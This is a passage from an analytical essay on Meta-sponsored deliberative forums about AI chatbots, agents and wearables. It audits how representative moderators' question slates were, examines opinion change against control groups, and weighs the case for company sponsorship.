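None of the four criteria measures whether a statement is true or whether its conclusion follows, so a vivid but misleading anecdote could score well on all of them. The study therefore supports the claim that nudged contributions are about as substantial as others, but it provides little evidence about whether people on the platform reason well. The knowledge gains in Finland are a good sign, but briefing materials and experts could have produced them even if nobody reasoned well in the discussions.

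*Beyond Polarization* (2026) takes a more direct approach by examining which arguments change minds. It links opinion change after deliberation to the "selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments", and reports that different notions of argument quality relate differently to opinion change. This is an association, and it does not show whether a moderator would have brought out better arguments.

### Do the experts get representative questions?

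De and colleagues audited the question slates from 12 sessions in three deliberations. Eight sessions were from a 2023 American event on democratic reform, and four were from Meta's forums on AI in 2023 and 2024.

Their standard, justified representation, comes from the theory of voting. If n participants share k questions, any group of n/k people with similar interests deserves one. Write u_i(q) for how much participant i values question q, and v_i(W) for how much she values her favourite question on slate W. The slate fails if there is a group S of at least n/k people, and some question q that a participant proposed, such that

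min over S of u_i(q) > max over S of v_i(W).

In other words, every member of the group values q more than any member values anything on the slate. To score a slate, De and colleagues find the largest group of any size with such a complaint and divide its size by n/k. A slate passes if its score is below 1, and lower scores are better.

One American session had 57 participants and eight questions, so a group needed at least eight people to deserve a question. The moderator's selection scored 0.84 because the largest group with a complaint had six members. The best possible selection from the participants' own questions scored 0.42, because the largest such group had three members.

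De and colleagues compared the questions the panel's moderator had chosen with a program's optimal selection from participants' questions and with new questions written by GPT-4o. They also scored random selections as a baseline.

| Slate | Scores across the 12 sessions | Sessions scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, average of 100 | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 |
| Moderator's choice | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 |
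| GPT-4o, average of 100 slates | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 |
| Optimal selection of participants' questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 |

Moderators usually did better than the average random slate, but they did worse in three sessions. The worst case was a session of Meta's 2023 forum with 293 participants and 11 questions. A group of 27 people was large enough to deserve a question, but the moderator's slate left out a group of about 60.

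A typical GPT-4o slate scored better than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions, though sometimes only slightly. Choosing the best of 100 slates made a large difference, which is a good reason to run the audit before using a model's first draft. The best GPT-4o slate matched or beat the optimal selection of participants' questions in six of the eight American sessions. In all four Meta sessions, which had more participants, the optimal selection of participants' questions scored better.

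The comparison was somewhat unfair to the moderators, because the program chose its slates to minimise the same score that De and colleagues used to evaluate the slates. Moderators may also care whether a question is clear and whether the experts can answer it. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which sponsored four of the sessions, although the audit's findings about Meta's events were not very favourable.

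Nobody asked participants which slate they preferred. De and colleagues instead assumed that a person values a question more the closer its meaning is to that of the question she proposed. They measured this closeness by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the questions. This method is fairly good at recognising duplicate questions, but a participant who asked about cost may have cared just as much about privacy. De and colleagues suggest checking their estimates with participants during a live event.

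## What did the public deliberations on AI find, and did they change anything?

Meta has sponsored most of the platform's deliberations on AI, under the name Community Forums. Its first two forums, in 2022, were on other subjects. According to Meta, the first, a pilot on climate misinformation, involved 257 people in five countries. The second, held in December on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, covered 32 countries and was the largest event on the platform. Forums on AI chatbots (2023), AI agents (2024) and AI wearables (2025) followed, and in 2025 Meta also joined five other companies in a shared forum on agents.

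### The 2023 forum on chatbots

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals on what principles should guide how generative AI deals with its users. Meta chose the four countries, which all have many Meta users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Goel was one of its nine contributors. The table gives the percentage in favour after deliberation.

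| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user doesn't know | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78 | 74 | 84 | 75 |
| The same, if the user can also see and delete the history | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user doesn't know | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
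| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Participants mostly objected to concealment. They accepted a chatbot that remembers them or seems human, provided the user knows about it.

Participants agreed less on how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, and no option won a majority in any country. Among Americans, the share who wanted a reminder with every response fell from 34% to 19%, while support rose for periodic reminders (27% to 37%) and for a single notice at sign-up (30% to 39%). Only 3% to 5% of participants in each country thought disclosure was unnecessary.

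The answers on romance depended heavily on wording. In Brazil, 38% wanted to let informed users do as they like with chatbots, "including romantic relationships", but 64% of the same group supported letting users, informed or not, interact with chatbots in any way they want within the law. The second proposal allows at least as much as the first, but it doesn't mention romance. A company could cite either answer as the considered view of Brazilians. The gap was smaller in the other countries, at 5 to 10 points.

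The share of US participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and it rose in the other three countries too. These figures combine answers to three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group only on the policy proposals, so some of this rise might have happened without the forum.

### How much of the change came from deliberating?

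People's answers can shift between two surveys because of the news, or because the first survey got them thinking. To allow for this, the organisers twice surveyed a control group of 1,108 people who did not deliberate. The difference in differences is the participants' average change minus the control group's.

Take the proposal to use past conversations even if the user doesn't know. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), the US participants' average fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 after rounding. The control group's fell by 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77. The difference in differences is therefore

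(−0.97) − (−0.37) = −0.60.

More than a third of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The other countries show how much the control group matters:

| Country | Participants' change | Control group's change | Net change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 | Yes |
| US | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 | Yes |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 | Yes |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 | No |

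German participants changed their views nearly as much as Americans did, but Germans who never deliberated also changed theirs, by half as much. The net changes in Germany and Spain were almost identical, though only Spain's was statistically significant, so the results do not show that deliberation worked in Spain and failed in Germany.

Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 ratings in each country. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. In the United States, only four of the 36 net changes were significant. So deliberation changed some opinions but left most roughly where they were. Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion people still hold after hearing the counterarguments is also worth knowing. That seems right, although a sponsor could have learned the same majority view from an ordinary survey for much less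 money.

The calculation assumes that without the forum, both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is more plausible when the groups start out alike, but in Germany they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 ratings. The widest gap was on romance with chatbots, which participants initially rated 3.77 and the control group 4.83. The participants' average then rose by 0.53 while the control group's barely changed, for a significant net change of 0.60. The discussion may have made participants more tolerant, or their low starting average may have been partly due to chance, in which case it would have risen without the forum.

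Chang and colleagues write that the organisers "assigned" people to the two groups, but do not say that they did so at random. Even random assignment would not have ensured that the groups were comparable, because 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The people who spent a weekend deliberating may have differed from those who only had to complete a survey.

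### Whom did the participants represent?

Chang and colleagues' claim that their results are "generalizable to the general population of each country" is hard to accept, because participants came from opt-in panels and about 9% of those interviewed took part. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, which people choose to join. Of these, 5,476 were interested in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part.

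YouGov then weighted the answers so that the sample matched each population on age, gender and education, and in the United States also on race. This weighting cannot correct for participants being unusually interested in AI. About 60% of US participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. American chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots in any way they like. If the sample had too many users, the US results overstate public support for such unrestricted use.

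The control group can't resolve this, because its members had also said they were interested. A better check would compare the participants' first answers with those of the 10,868 people who were not interested, if YouGov asked them about the same proposals.

The lopsided results would probably survive a moderate bias in the sample. Even a group of sceptics seems unlikely to want chatbots to pass as human in secret. The same bias could more easily overturn narrow results, such as the 52% of Americans who favoured very humanlike chatbots if users know they are talking to one.

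### From chatbots to agents and glasses

In October 2024 Meta ran the forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Nearly 900 people deliberated and 1,033 formed the control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Goel did not co-author that report.

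The 19 proposals covered how far agents should personalise their behaviour and how they should interact with people. Participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory switched on by default or be asked for consent only once. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, reports that participants were also less comfortable with agents completing tasks without showing what they were doing. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. They also liked humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, but wanted to know when an agent was doing so.

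Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal jointly sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, where 503 people in India and the United States considered how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses. They became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing.

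Meta's other forum that month covered frontier AI and wearables, particularly AI glasses that can process and record the wearer's surroundings. It had 319 participants in the US (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and 261 in India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The table shows the percentage who supported each proposal.

| Proposal | US before | US after | India before | India after |
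|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to record | 18 | 16 | 53 | 39 |
| The user controls when glasses process and record | 73 | 86 | 81 | 81 |
| People decide for themselves how to use glasses in public | 59 | 68 | 73 | 71 |
| Governments decide how people use glasses in public | 32 | 39 | 65 | 74 |
| No rules for glasses in public | 36 | 24 | 42 | 37 |

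American and Indian participants both wanted the user to control recording, and about 80% in each country also wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules. The two groups differed most over government. Some Americans distrusted its motives and competence, while one Indian participant called it the "strongest authority".

The Indian figures need some caution. At least half the participants supported rule-making in public places by each of governments, individuals, companies and the AI assistant on the glasses, which may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements. The sample, which the lab calls representative, was 62% male and only 18% rural, in a country where most people live in rural areas. The lab surveyed a control group before and after the event, but its two reports compare that group with the participants only beforehand, so readers cannot calculate how much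 more the participants' views changed than the control group's on any of these questions.

Over 90% of participants in each country agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% of the Americans and 51% of the Indians agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". A tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated the Indian figure, but even the American figure is high for a platform whose designers put so much weight on neutrality. Participants may have been thinking of the on-screen arguments or the prompts to move on. The nudges to speak are unlikely to be the reason, because a fault kept them off participants' screens that month.

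Americans had become less positive about AI by then. Before the 2025 forum, 38% of US participants saw its impact on their lives as positive, and 47% did afterwards, which was still lower than the 2023 participants' figure before they deliberated. The lab reports a 9.7-point drop between the 2023 and 2025 post-deliberation figures, but its own numbers differ by 7.2 points. The 2023 and 2025 participants were different people, and a change in who signed up could explain part of the gap.

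Governments and civic groups have used the lab's method for questions about AI too. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a national deliberation that Taiwan held in 2024 on using AI to improve the integrity of information. The lab has also run deliberations on AI in schools, and others with the Internet Governance Forum. Siu has announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda.

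### What did the companies change?

Meta has linked a few product decisions to the forums. It says the metaverse forum played a direct role in adding mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool, to the options for creators on Horizon, its virtual-world platform. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the chatbot forum guided features that notify users about what the AI is doing. Meta also says the chatbot forum shaped its approach to chatbot memory and helped a team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents.

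There is less evidence that the later forums changed anything. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists findings but no product change. Meta interprets these findings as showing that the public in those five countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", which is also the product Meta wants to build. The only follow-up mentioned in Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* is that product teams receive briefings. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the Industry-Wide Forum underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards.

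The claims about changed products all come from Meta, and the company gives too little detail for outsiders to check them. It doesn't describe what its teams had planned before the forum or which findings they rejected. On chatbot memory, for example, Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. That summary is accurate, but 67% to 78% of participants in each country already held this view before they deliberated, and Meta may well have wanted the feature anyway.

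A stronger test of whether deliberation changes anything would be whether a sponsor acts on a finding that goes against its interests. More than 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, but Meta does not mention this in its account of what the 2023 forum changed. It may have acted on the finding without publicising it. Meta could settle such questions by responding publicly to each proposal, including those it rejected.

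In *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it uses the results, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants what came of their input. Meta is also supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the forums' data. They could check the lab's analysis of opinion, but they can't learn from survey data why a product team made a decision.

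### Should companies sponsor these forums?

Defenders of the forums argue that AI is developing quickly and that most people know little about it. An ordinary poll on AI agents would collect many answers from people who had never thought about the subject. The organisers want to learn what "an informed public would like AI technologies to do for them", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Fishkin argues that involving the public builds trust and helps align AI with society's values. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president for AI policy, argues, more practically, that technology serves people better when companies build it around their feedback. Meta says it chose broad questions of principle in 2023 so that its teams could return to the answers as products changed.

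A company sponsor also has engineers who can act on the results the next month, which a university or a charity does not.

The main objection is that the sponsor decides what to ask. Meta's published criteria call for topics that are significant, difficult and broad, but Meta applies them. All 38 proposals in 2023 concerned how chatbots should behave and what people should be able to do with them. None covered whether a company should release a given chatbot or who should oversee it, so participants could not weigh in on those decisions, however strict their answers. The wearables forum went further by asking whether governments, companies or users should set the rules.

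Outside experts limit the sponsor's influence over the briefing materials. An advisory committee vets them, and for the Industry-Wide Forum the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The results don't look like marketing either, since American opposition to always-on glasses rose from 55% to 73% at an event sponsored by a company that makes wearables. But the share of participants with a positive view of AI rose in all 11 national deliberations that Meta sponsored or co-sponsored between 2023 and 2025 and for which the lab gives figures. That could be because participants learned about AI and tried it, or because of how the briefings present it. Publishing the control groups' answers to the same question would show how much of the rise the events caused, but not which part of the events caused it.

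The second objection is that the answers are not binding. Before the 2023 forum, Meta promised only that the resulting principles "could then help inform our systems" (*Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, 2023). The cities that used Goel's budgeting software, by contrast, allocated money according to the votes. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and objects that a few executives and officials now make the big decisions without political accountability. By that standard, the forums do best on transparency, because the lab publishes even awkward results, and worst on accountability, because Meta faces no formal consequence for ignoring the results.

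In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems, a question unlikely to come up in a product forum. Its independence would also be a weakness unless governments or companies agreed in advance to follow its decisions.

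Goel and the other contributors to the 2024 report take a more general position. They conclude that society can prepare for AI only by engaging with both the people who use it and those who don't, and they relay participants' concerns about lost jobs, privacy violations and misinformation. Both Meta and Landemore could accept this argument for consulting the public, but it leaves open who should choose the questions and whether anyone should have to act on the answers.
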